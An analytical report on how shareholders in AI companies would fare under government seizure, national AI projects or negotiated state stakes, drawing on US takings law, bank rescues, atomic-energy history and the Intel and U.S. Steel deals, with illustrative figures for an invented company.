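The land in *Miller* lay near Shasta in California, where the government had to move a railway line that a new reservoir would flood. When Congress authorised the project in August 1937, surveyors had already staked out possible routes. Developers subdivided the surrounding brush land, and a settlement grew up on it. In December 1938 the government took strips of land for the track. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the owners could not claim any rise in value after August 1937 that came from the likelihood of the taking, since that rise reflected only guesses about what the government would have to pay. But if the government later takes land outside the project's probable area, the payment includes any value the land gained from being near the project. The Court repeated this distinction in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970).

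In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which set the rule for scarce goods, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the owner of a requisitioned tug could not be paid for the part of its market price that came from the government's own need for ships. Justice William Douglas called that part "hold-up value". The owner had bought the worn-out tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent another $5,700 on repairs. The War Shipping Administration requisitioned it that October and offered him $9,000. A lower court found that the tug would have sold for $15,500 in New York, and that $5,000 of this came from wartime harbour traffic and the government's need for ships. It had not worked out how much of the $5,000 came from the government's need, so the Supreme Court reversed its award. The Court told it to deduct any rise due to the government's need for that kind of vessel,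 to its earlier requisitions of similar vessels, or to the reasonable prospect of another requisition. Owners could still be paid for rises that came from higher prices or earnings in general.

Justice Felix Frankfurter's dissent offers the best argument shareholders could use. Once the government has taken some tugs, he wrote, the remaining ones cost more because other tug operators need them, and any buyer would have to pay the higher price. The owner of a remaining tug would have had that value even if the government had taken no more. Frankfurter also doubted that anyone could trace one buyer's effect on prices in a wartime market.

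No court has applied these rules to an AI company, but the three deductions would apply fairly easily. A court could deduct any rise in the share price that came from the military's urgent need for the company's models, from customers who moved to the company after the government took a rival, or from investors' hopes of a generous buyout. Suppose the invented company has a market value of $1.1 trillion on the day of the seizure, of which $800 billion comes from private customers, $200 billion from the government's need for the models, and $100 billion from hopes of a buyout. A court that followed *Cors* strictly would award $800 billion, so the fund would receive $8 million for shares with a market price of $11 million.

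Of the two deductions, only the $200 billion lowers the fund's retained fraction, because without a seizure the company could have gone on selling to the Pentagon at whatever price the Pentagon was willing to pay. The $100 billion would never have existed without the prospect of a seizure, so losing it is not a loss against the baseline. The fund therefore gets $8 million against a baseline of $10 million, a retained fraction of 0.8.

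In a real case, the two sides would dispute how much of the company's price comes from ordinary demand. Part of an AI company's price may reflect investors' belief that the leader in AI will be indispensable to every government. The government's lawyers would call that special value to the state, which *Miller* excludes. The company's lawyers would answer that banks, drug companies and allied governments are bidding for the same models, so the demand is ordinary. *Cors* helps the company because it limits the deduction to the government's effect on the particular market and requires findings about the amount. Defence customers provide only 5 percent of the invented company's value, so its defence business alone would justify a deduction of at most $50 billion. To deduct $200 billion, the government would have to prove what investors expected.

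The threat of a seizure may also push the price down before the taking. Under the Uniform Relocation Act of 1970, federal agencies are to ignore any rise or fall in price caused by their own project. But the act covers land and gives owners no right to sue, so shareholders would have to persuade a court to treat shares the same way.

### Shareholders in rescued companies

On September 16, 2008, the insurer AIG faced bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion at 12 percent interest, on condition that the government received 79.9 percent of AIG's equity. AIG's chief executive had to leave, and its ordinary shareholders got no vote on the deal. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by an earlier AIG chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for more than $40 billion on behalf of about 275,000 shareholders.

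In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that the government had treated AIG much more harshly than other institutions. It had offered Citibank and Morgan Stanley loans at 3.25 to 3.5 percent and demanded no equity from them. He ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take a borrower's shares, so the deal was an illegal exaction, in which officials demand property they have no right to in return for something they may lawfully do. ABI's *Revisiting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Takings Lawsuits* traces the idea to a Supreme Court decision of 1884. The shareholders had no takings claim, because only an authorised act can be a taking. Although the Treasury had made a profit of $22.7 billion, Wheeler awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worth zero without the loan.

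Two years later the shareholders lost even the finding that the deal was illegal. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that a claim over the government's acquisition of new shares belongs to the company rather than to its shareholders, and AIG's board had already refused to sue.

AIG's shareholders lost about four fifths of the company compared with a loan on the terms other institutions got, but they lost nothing compared with bankruptcy, because they kept a fifth of a company that survived. The government could not use the bankruptcy comparison against a profitable AI company, but the ruling on who may sue would still apply if the state acquired its stake through newly issued shares. Outside shareholders in Anthropic would then depend on the board, which they do not choose, to bring the claim.

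When a rescued company recovers, the government can take most of the gains, as it did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September 2008 a federal regulator put both into conservatorship, a form of government control meant to preserve a failing company. The Treasury promised them money, of which they drew about $187 billion, in return for preferred shares with a 10 percent dividend and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. In August 2012 the Treasury and the regulator replaced the 10 percent dividend with a quarterly payment of nearly all the companies' net worth above a small reserve. Housing was recovering, and in 2013 alone the companies paid about $130 billion.

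Shareholders sued in several courts. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the regulator had acted within its powers as conservator. In 2022 the Federal Circuit rejected the takings claims, partly because the shareholders had invested in companies that the law already allowed the government to take control of. In 2023 a jury awarded some shareholders $612 million for breach of an implied promise of fair dealing, but by 2019 the Treasury had received about $300 billion. If Congress created a similar regime for AI companies in financial or safety trouble, people who bought shares afterwards would find it hard to argue that they had not expected the government to use it.

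Shareholders in the British bank Northern Rock got nothing when the government nationalised it in February 2008. The bank had survived on Bank of England loans since a run in September 2007. The statute provided for compensation, but it required the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support and that the bank could not continue trading. On those assumptions the valuer concluded that the shares, which had last traded at about 90 pence, were worth nothing. Hedge funds that held shares argued that the bank had been solvent and had only run short of cash. The English courts rejected their case, as did the European Court of Human Rights in 2012, ruling that the owners had no claim to value that public support had created.

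That reasoning is close to the rule in *Cors*, but Congress would have less freedom than Parliament to choose the assumptions. The Supreme Court held in *Monongahela* (1893) that judges, not the legislature, decide the measure of compensation. A healthy AI company should therefore be safe from a Northern Rock valuation. It would be much less safe if it had committed to more computing capacity than it could pay for and private investors stopped lending, because the government might then be its only lender. For a shareholder worried about nationalization, a company's debts and purchase commitments therefore matter as well as its politics.

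### Whether weights, secrets and know-how are property

Model weights and training methods account for much of an AI company's value, and the Takings Clause protects them only if they are property. Musser thinks they are, mainly as trade secrets. Copyright probably does not cover weights, because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them. Patents fit only some AI inventions and may not count as property under the clause. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets do count. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a pesticide maker's confidential data to approve competitors' products.

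*Monsanto* suggests that the government might have to pay if it copied a company's weights for a government project, even though the company would still have its copy. The payment could be closer to a licence fee than to the value of the company. Publishing the weights would be worse for the owner, since a trade secret stops being property once it is public.

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data, is the first real test of this argument for AI. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data behind their models. In its motion for an injunction, xAI (2026) claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without payment. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, but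 found that it had described the industry in general terms and never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its methods of cleaning data distinctive. However, Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as writing that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets".

The appeal does not look promising for xAI. The Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical when they heard it on November 18 (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), and they had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). One weakness of the case is that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks that if the state accepts those, xAI will have to explain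 why its own summary would reveal more. In xAI's favour, he notes that a company's claim depends on whether it could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information, and the law covers models released as far back as 2022.

That test gives governments a way to avoid paying later. Musser suggests that a law could require companies to disclose information to officials as a condition of a licence, without promising to keep it secret. Shareholders would then have a stronger claim to compensation for older models than for new ones. Some scholars think such a condition would itself be unconstitutional.

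Staff know-how has less protection. Written training recipes and records of failed experiments can be trade secrets, but an engineer's general skill belongs to the engineer, so neither the company nor the state can own it. The wartime gold order depended on miners choosing to move to other mines, and the Supreme Court stressed that the order had not drafted them. If a company's best researchers resigned on the day of a seizure, the government would get less than it paid for, so its lawyers would probably argue that a willing buyer would have offered less because of that risk.

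### What the fund could expect to receive

If the government took the invented company, the fund with $10 million of shares could face outcomes as far apart as these:

- **High: $10 million, a retained fraction of 1.** Congress authorises the purchase, the government pays the market price on the day, and the court finds that private demand supports all of it.
- **Middle: about $7.8 million, or 0.78.** The court deducts a fifth of the value as due to the government's own need, which leaves $8 million. The government deposits $6 million at once and contests the rest for three years, then pays it with 4 percent annual interest. For a fund that could have earned 8 percent, the late payment is worth about $1.8 million on the day of the seizure.
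- **Low: about $2 million, or 0.2.** The company runs short of cash, or its managers give in to a threat, and it issues new shares that give the state 79.9 percent for almost nothing. The board does not sue, and the shareholders cannot.

The middle figure is the most sensible for an openly authorised seizure of a healthy company. Every percentage point off the valuation would save the Treasury $10 billion, so the government would have good reason to argue *Cors* as far as it could. Paying the high figure would cost about as much as the United States spends on defence in a year, so officials who wanted control of an AI company would be tempted to look for a way to get it without buying the company.

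## National AI projects and what each design does to existing owners

A government can also get control of the most advanced AI through a national AI project, a programme in which the state leads, merges or commissions AI development. Under most proposals and predictions, the companies' shares would stay in private hands. An owner's losses then depend on the terms on which the company takes part, or on what it is still allowed to do if it stays outside.

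### What the proposals ask for

The main official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as humans at every kind of thinking. The proposed measures are milder than the name suggests. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI-related goods a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the original Manhattan Project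 and the Apollo programme had worked the same way.

None of this changes anyone's shareholding, but a DX rating would let companies inside the programme get their chips before companies outside it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes much further in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running the country's effort to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He argues that startups cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, that no government will leave such a powerful weapon to a chief executive, and that competing companies would not slow down to solve safety problems. He expects officials to act late but quickly, as they did in March 2020, when they went within weeks from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income on it.

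Aschenbrenner thinks a national AI project could stop short of literal nationalization. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government might then work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Once the dangerous period was over, the companies would go back to civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology for the 707. He leaves open who would own the joint venture and what existing shareholders would get when their companies joined.

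*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a fictional scenario, is more specific about money. In 2026 the Pentagon signs a contract with the market leader, an invented company called OpenBrain. In February 2027 officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain, but the president's advisers from the technology industry warn him against it, and he only adds security requirements to the contract. The government later amends the contract to create an oversight committee. In the ending where the United States slows down, the government also merges OpenBrain's rivals into it. The rivals could hold out for enormous payments for their computing capacity, but their leaders accept token payments in return for places in the merged organization for themselves and much of their staff. The government never seizes any shares, but this is the worst outcome for the rivals' outside shareholders in any of these forecasts.

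Other forecasters doubt that there will be a single project. They expect soft nationalization, in which officials add one control after another and stop when they have what they need. A full takeover would be hard because investors have put more than $1 trillion into the industry, tens of thousands of people work in it, and companies such as Google have built their main products around their models. It may also be unnecessary, since officials could demand reports on training runs, station inspectors inside the labs as they do at nuclear plants, approve large training runs and major customers, or appoint directors. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that governments have mostly just bought the electricity, steel and computing their armies depend on. Even the AI 2027 scenario does not forecast full nationalization, and *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the companies' likely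 position to that of uranium miners.

The disagreement is mostly about speed. Gradual control works if officials see a danger coming and have months to respond, but Aschenbrenner expects a year in which the situation changes every week. The disagreement is also about espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading US labs as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and if that is right, inspectors and reports may not be enough. For shareholders, though, the two forecasts are similar, because in both the companies probably stay private and the state controls what they do.

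### What the US government has started

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for science. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

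CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some of the new machines (CSET 2025). The largest, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Oracle helped to design it. AMD and HPE are building others at Oak Ridge. So far the state is using its project to buy from the chip and cloud companies and work with the AI companies, not to replace them.

Washington has moved faster on access to models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary arrangement for labs to give officials access to new models for 30 days before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Several executives reportedly now think that officials expect this access whether or not the law requires it. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to offer Mythos, its strongest model,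 to more customers. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials feared that criminals or foreign states would use the model for cyberattacks, and they worried that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve new customers as well as the government. The capacity concern should matter more to shareholders, because it means the state was competing with paying customers for the company's output.

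A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning. OpenAI wants a stronger federal body to test models and a single national law to replace state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That could help shareholders, because a company that passed one federal test would avoid fifty sets of rules. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that officials have also discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies.

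The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in stages. Officials would first get information about models, then a say over releases and customers, and then secret development work and first claim on computing capacity. A takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or after a crisis. The request about Mythos and the June export restriction on Anthropic already gave officials a say over customers. A sudden Chinese advance, or an army that could not fight without the models, would push the government further.

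### What owners keep under each design

The proposals follow five designs. The rough figures below apply to the hypothetical $1 trillion company, which earns $30 billion a year on revenue of $60 billion. They assume that the government pays only what each design includes.

| Design | What happens to the company | Retained fraction | Bad case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor | Keeps its business and does some work for the state at a fee | 0.95 | 0.15 |
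| State laboratory | Competes with a government lab for staff and defence work | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Licence and cap | Needs permission to release its best models or add customers | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Merger | Puts its frontier research into a joint venture with the state | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| Ban | Stops frontier training and sells older models | 0.2 | 0.05 |

When a company works as a government contractor, its owners' profit depends on the fee. For research with unpredictable costs, the US government often pays the costs plus a fixed fee, which the law limits to 15 percent of the estimated cost. The invented company normally earns a profit equal to 100 percent of its costs. If it permanently moved a tenth of its business to government work, it would lose $2.55 billion of its $30 billion profit, leaving a fraction of about 0.91 of the original profit. Another $7 billion a year of new government work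 at the same fee would raise the fraction to 0.95. If all of its existing business moved to government work, profit would fall to $4.5 billion and the fraction to 0.15.

Fees could still be large if Congress spent trillions on AI, as Aschenbrenner expects. A 15% fee on $1 trillion would be $150 billion, five times what the company earns now. But most of the money would go to chips and power, and officials would have little reason to pay an AI company a fee on things the government could buy for itself.

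A state laboratory would hurt owners least if it kept to science and defence. Only 5 percent of the company's value comes from defence customers, and the lab would probably take just part of that business, along with some researchers. Owners would lose more if the lab published good models free of charge. If that forced the company to cut prices and permanently cost it a fifth of its profit, the fraction of value that owners keep would be 0.8.

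Under a licence, a 30-day wait before each release costs owners less than 1 percent if every competitor waits too. Limits on sales cost much more. If 30 percent of the company's value comes from models that officials consider too dangerous for general sale, and approved customers provide half of the demand for them, owners lose 15 percent. A deliberate slowdown would cost even more. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If half the company's value rests on profits from superintelligence, and those profits arrive ten years later than investors had expected, the company keeps about 73 percent of its value, assuming an 8 percent return. The plan would also spread power over more companies and countries, which would probably reduce a leading company's share further.

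Some of this loss might come back, because a licence also makes it harder for new rivals to start.

A merger could have almost any effect on shareholders. Suppose half of a company's value comes from models it has yet to build, and it puts that half into a joint venture in which the government takes a 50 percent stake without paying. Owners keep 0.75 of their original value. If the venture also had to wait five years before selling to civilians, the owners' stake in it would lose about a third of its value, leaving them with 0.67 in total. The 0.1 in the table applies to OpenBrain's rivals, which hand over their computing capacity for token payments. OpenBrain's own shareholders might do well out of the same deal, since their company gets that capacity almost free. A fund that owned shares in every leading lab would lose less than one that had picked a single rival.

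Outside shareholders may not be able to stop such a deal. Under Delaware law, which covers Anthropic and many other large US companies, a company needs a majority of the votes to sell substantially all its assets, and Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the general vote. Shareholders could sue directors who accepted jobs or power in exchange for the company's assets, and Delaware judges examine such conflicts closely. They would have a much weaker claim against the government, which could argue that the company had agreed.

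The government may not need a new law to ban private frontier training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to direct so much computing capacity to a state project that nobody else could train a leading model. The company would keep its shares and existing models, but customers would leave as better models appeared elsewhere. If profit halved every year, the company's future profit would be worth about $50 billion today. The government would also need data centres. If the company owned them and the state paid a market rent, they might be worth another $150 billion. The total would be $200 billion, or 0.2. A company that rents its data centres would have only the $50 billion, or 0.05. Courts might well treat the order as they treated the wartime closure of the gold mines and award no compensation.

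### What happened to the owners of atomic technology

The atomic programme used several of these designs in turn. During the war, the US government paid for the plants, owned them, and hired companies to build and run them at cost plus a fixed fee. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. It asked for a fee of only one dollar because it had been accused of profiteering in the First World War. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge for $22,500 a month, plus a few thousand dollars for each production unit. Its fees came to little more than $1 million a year, while the government spent nearly $500 million on the plant.

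An AI company whose only income was fees of this size would lose almost all its value. The wartime contractors' shareholders lost very little because the bomb was a small part of their companies' business, and DuPont, for example, went back to making nylon. Google would still have its advertising business, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have nothing comparable.

Congress then created a state monopoly through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it. The act also barred patents on atomic weapons and on making fissionable material, though inventors could ask for compensation. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues had patented a way of slowing neutrons that reactors later depended on. The government paid $300,000 for the rights in 1953, far less than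 the inventors had asked.

Some companies benefited from the government's nuclear monopoly. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946, also for a dollar, on condition that the government build it a nuclear laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York. Eight years later Congress let private firms own reactors under licence, and General Electric had staff who knew how to build them. In 1957 Congress also capped the industry's liability for accidents. The government still owned the reactor fuel until 1964 and controlled uranium enrichment until the 1990s.

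Aschenbrenner cites civilian nuclear power as a reason for optimism, since private business flourished once the government had the weapons it wanted, but the delay matters more to an investor. The first large plant built entirely with private money, Dresden in Illinois, opened in 1960, fourteen years after the government's nuclear monopoly began. Discounted at 8 percent a year, a profit that arrives fourteen years late is worth about 34 percent as much. That suggests shareholders would keep a similar share of their value if the state shut an AI company out of its main business and later let it back in, assuming the company survived the wait.

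### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between atomic energy in the 1940s and AI today is who paid to develop it. In 1942 hardly anyone had invested in atomic energy, so Congress could create a monopoly in 1946 without taking much from anyone. AI companies' shareholders have paid for most of the research and many of the data centres, and their shares have a market price. Copying the 1946 act today would mean compensating those owners or fighting them in court, so officials are more likely to choose a design that doesn't require compensation, such as a cap on customers.

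Relying on private money also makes the companies fragile. The blogger jhallard, who spent several years in a technical job at a frontier lab, imagines a conflict between a lab and the government in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The company has promised to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity and needs new investors to pay for it. The government forces it to retrain a model, and several senior researchers resign. Investors worry about what the state will demand next, the valuation falls, and the company can no longer raise the money it has promised to spend. Officials then rescue it in return for board seats, and it falls behind its competitors.

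jhallard admits that the details are invented. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon did not test the story, because nobody forced the company to retrain anything. If the story is right, the contractor's 0.95 is too high for a company whose staff object to the work.

A government has a reason to treat AI companies gently, because their researchers could resign. Manhattan Project scientists mostly wanted to build the bomb before Germany did, but many leading AI researchers are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. jhallard expects the staff who stay to slow down, with fewer late nights and more cautious paperwork, which no contract can prevent. This protection for the companies may not last. Aschenbrenner expects AI to do most of the labs' research by the time the project matters, and a lab with few human researchers would lose little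 if they resigned.

Another difference is that the US government was the only lawful buyer of plutonium in 1946, while AI companies sell to businesses and consumers all over the world. The invented company gets 40 percent of its value from abroad. A secret national project would have to turn many of these customers away, and they could switch to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Cairo Review argues that the June export restriction has already made those models more attractive, because Washington cannot switch them off. Any design that cuts off foreign customers therefore destroys value that the state does not gain, and it helps China, which most supporters of a national project want to beat.

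### What shareholders in Chinese AI companies keep

The Chinese government has less need for a national project because it can already direct private companies, which the Cairo Review calls state steering. Companies must register their models with regulators, officials decide who can use state computing capacity, and state-owned firms are major customers. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies also bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats, an arrangement close to a golden share. Funds owned by cities, including Hangzhou and Zhuhai, bought into the model developer Zhipu in 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that state-owned firms made up 54 percent of the market value of China's 100 largest listed companies by June 2024.

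Beijing also has reasons to hold back. A takeover might drive away the engineers who make a lab valuable, and a 2025 law promises support for private business. In the Cairo Review's view, officials would probably first try stricter licences and more party officials inside the company, and would consider seizure only if a lab became indispensable and resisted them, or in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan.

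Shareholders can lose heavily without a seizure, as Alibaba's did. In November 2020 regulators stopped the listing of its financial affiliate Ant after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Its New York shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022, while the Nasdaq index ended roughly where it had started. New competitors and a weak Chinese economy explain part of the fall, and the shares later recovered some of it. Shareholders in a Chinese AI company might keep a fraction of 0.9 of their value if it stays on good terms with officials and 0.5 if it does not. Investors have known about this risk since 2020, so Chinese share prices already reflect some of it.

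## Government shareholdings reached by agreement

The US government now acquires shares in companies without seizing them, as the Chinese state did with ByteDance. By December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress did not approve the deals, and some of the companies that agreed to them had little choice.

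The government has given different things in return for its stakes. The Defense Department agreed to pay Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company, $35.6 million for 10 percent. The Department of Energy let Lithium Americas put off loan payments and got warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, for 5 percent of the company. Intel gave the government shares in return for grants that had not yet been paid out, and the Japanese buyer of U.S. Steel accepted a government veto in return for permission to complete the purchase.

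A shareholder should first find out whether the company is issuing new shares. If the state buys existing shares on the market, nobody else's percentage changes, but new shares dilute every other holder, and only the state's payment can make up for that. The price therefore matters, as does whether the money is really new. The other terms to check are the state's voting rights, any vetoes, and any warrants that let it buy more shares.

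### Intel

The chipmaker Intel was short of money in the summer of 2025. The Biden administration had awarded it up to $7.9 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories, and had paid out $2.2 billion. The Trump administration was holding back the rest.

On August 7 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. The two men met four days later, and on August 18 a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, offered to release the money in exchange for about a tenth of the company. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro warned its finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said he could not predict the consequences of a refusal. The notes became public through a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, who accuses the directors of giving in to extortion.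 Intel's lawyers say that there was some negotiation and that the deal made the remaining grants available at once, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* reports. According to Paisner, the board first heard of the demand on August 20. Intel signed on August 22.

Under the deal Intel announced, the government bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, $8.9 billion in all. The market price was just under $25, which gave the government a paper gain of about $1.9 billion on the first day (Price and Liedtke, 2025). The money consisted of $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion that Intel had already won under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Trump wrote afterwards that the government had "paid nothing for these Shares".

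The government got no board seat and no right to inside information. It must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions such as votes that could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington. It also got a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but it can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent.

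Under its agreement with the government, Intel set aside 158.7 million of the government's shares and releases them as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If Intel stops being eligible for the payments, the government gets half of the remaining shares without paying, and Intel cancels the rest. If 100 million were left, the government would receive 50 million, worth about $2.8 billion at the price in early November 2026. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that by late September Intel had released only about 24 million that year.

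The size of the stake also needs checking. Intel gave it as 9.9 percent, but this was apparently a percentage of the shares that existed before the deal. Intel also described the warrant's 240.5 million shares as 5 percent, which implies a total of about 4.81 billion shares after the deal. The government's shares are 9 percent of that total.

How much the other shareholders lost in the deal depends on whether Intel would have received the $8.9 billion without it. Suppose the company was worth about $100 billion before counting that money. If Intel would have received the full amount anyway, the other shareholders gave up 9 percent of the company for nothing, and their retained fraction was 0.91. If the administration would have withheld the money permanently, the company gained $8.9 billion by agreeing, and the fraction was about 0.99. Since withholding an awarded grant is itself an action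 by the state, 0.91 is the fairer starting point. It is somewhat too low, though, because the original grants depended on construction and production milestones that Intel might have missed. The deal removed those conditions and ended the government's right to claw back the $2.2 billion it had already paid.

### What Intel's share price can show

The government's Intel holding was worth about $61 billion, or about $141 a share, at the record close on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion, or about $55 a share, on November 6 (Phillips 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip*). Even after that 60 percent fall, anyone who had held Intel shares since the agreement had more than doubled their money.

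The stake may still have harmed Intel's other shareholders, because harm should be measured against what their shares would have been worth without the deal. The government's stake is worth $24 billion and cost $8.9 billion, some of which the government has yet to pay. If Intel would have received its grants and recovered without the deal, the whole $24 billion would have belonged to the other shareholders. If it would have recovered even without the grants, they are about $15 billion worse off.

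The defence of the deal is that the government helped cause the recovery. Shapiro had told Intel to consider the value of having a friend in the administration, including the help that friend could give it with customers. If some of Intel's later orders came that way, the benefit may have covered what the stake cost shareholders. Nobody can measure this from the share price, because the shares lost 60 percent over the summer and autumn of 2026 while the government held its stake, so other things evidently move the price much more. If Washington did steer customers to Intel, rival chipmakers lost those orders, so a fund that owned the whole industry gained less than Intel's shareholders did.

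Some of the costs may also come later. Intel warned investors in 2025 that the government's stake reduced other stockholders' voting rights and might limit future transactions that would benefit them, according to The Nightly's *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales*. It also warned that foreign governments might apply their subsidy rules to the company. If Intel sold most of its foundry business while its shares stood at $55, the government could use its warrant to buy 240.5 million of them at $20 each, gaining roughly $8 billion at the other holders' expense. Intel might therefore keep a business that its owners would be better off selling.

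Intel's deal is also a poor guide to what a profitable AI company would agree to, because Intel needed the cash. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale in November, so it does not need government money.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for $55 a share in cash. President Biden blocked the sale on national security grounds. U.S. Steel's annual profit fell from $895 million in 2023 to $384 million in 2024, according to The Daily Upside. President Trump allowed the sale in June 2025, after Nippon promised $11 billion of new investment and gave the president a golden share.

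The share pays no dividend, and the president cannot transfer it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). It lets the government appoint one independent director and requires the company to get the president's consent for certain decisions, such as cutting the promised investment. While Trump is in office, he can give that consent himself or delegate the power. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, according to S&P Global. In a memorandum, Trump described the share as a way to make sure the company keeps its American plants running. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

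U.S. Steel's old shareholders probably gained from the golden share, because without it they might not have got their $55 a share. Nippon bears the cost, since it may not be able to close plants that lose money. If a veto made the hypothetical $1 trillion company keep an operation that lost $1 billion a year, its profit would fall from $30 billion to $29 billion, and the fund would keep about 0.97 of its value. A veto over releasing new models would cost shareholders far more. It would work like the licence design for a national project, under which owners kept about 0.85 of their value.

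Officials who want control of an AI company would have more use for a golden share than for ordinary shares. At Anthropic, for example, the founders can outvote all other shareholders with their 50.1 percent, so a 5 percent stake would give the state money but no say. The other owners mainly need to work out the dilution if a company offers the government ordinary shares, but if officials ask for a veto, owners need to read the list of decisions it covers.

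### What a 5 percent stake costs the fund

The fund owns $10 million of shares in the invented company, and the state ends up with 5 percent of the company. How much value the fund has left depends on what the state gives in return.

| What the state gives | Fund's holding | Retained fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, for new shares | $9.5 million | 0.95 |
| Money it already owed the company, for new shares | $9.5 million | 0.95 |
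| New money at Intel's discount of about 17 percent, for new shares | $9.9 million | 0.99 |
| New money at the full market price, for new shares | $10 million | 1 |
| The market price, paid to existing holders who want to sell | $10 million | 1 |

The second row is based on Intel and assumes that the grants were certain. In that case the "payment" adds nothing to what the company would have had anyway, so shareholders lose the full amount of the dilution.

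The state might pay with government contracts, but they would have to be very large. To make up for giving away a 5 percent stake, the company would need contracts that it would not have won anyway, and these would have to raise its value by about $53 billion. At the invented company's valuation of 33 times its yearly profit, that takes about $1.6 billion of extra profit every year, permanently. If government work earned the company's usual margin, $3.2 billion of new sales a year would be enough. With the 15 percent fee that the law allows on cost-plus research, it would need work costing about $10.5 billion a year. If the contracts lasted only four years, they would have to bring in almost $16 billion of profit a year, more than half of what the company earns now.

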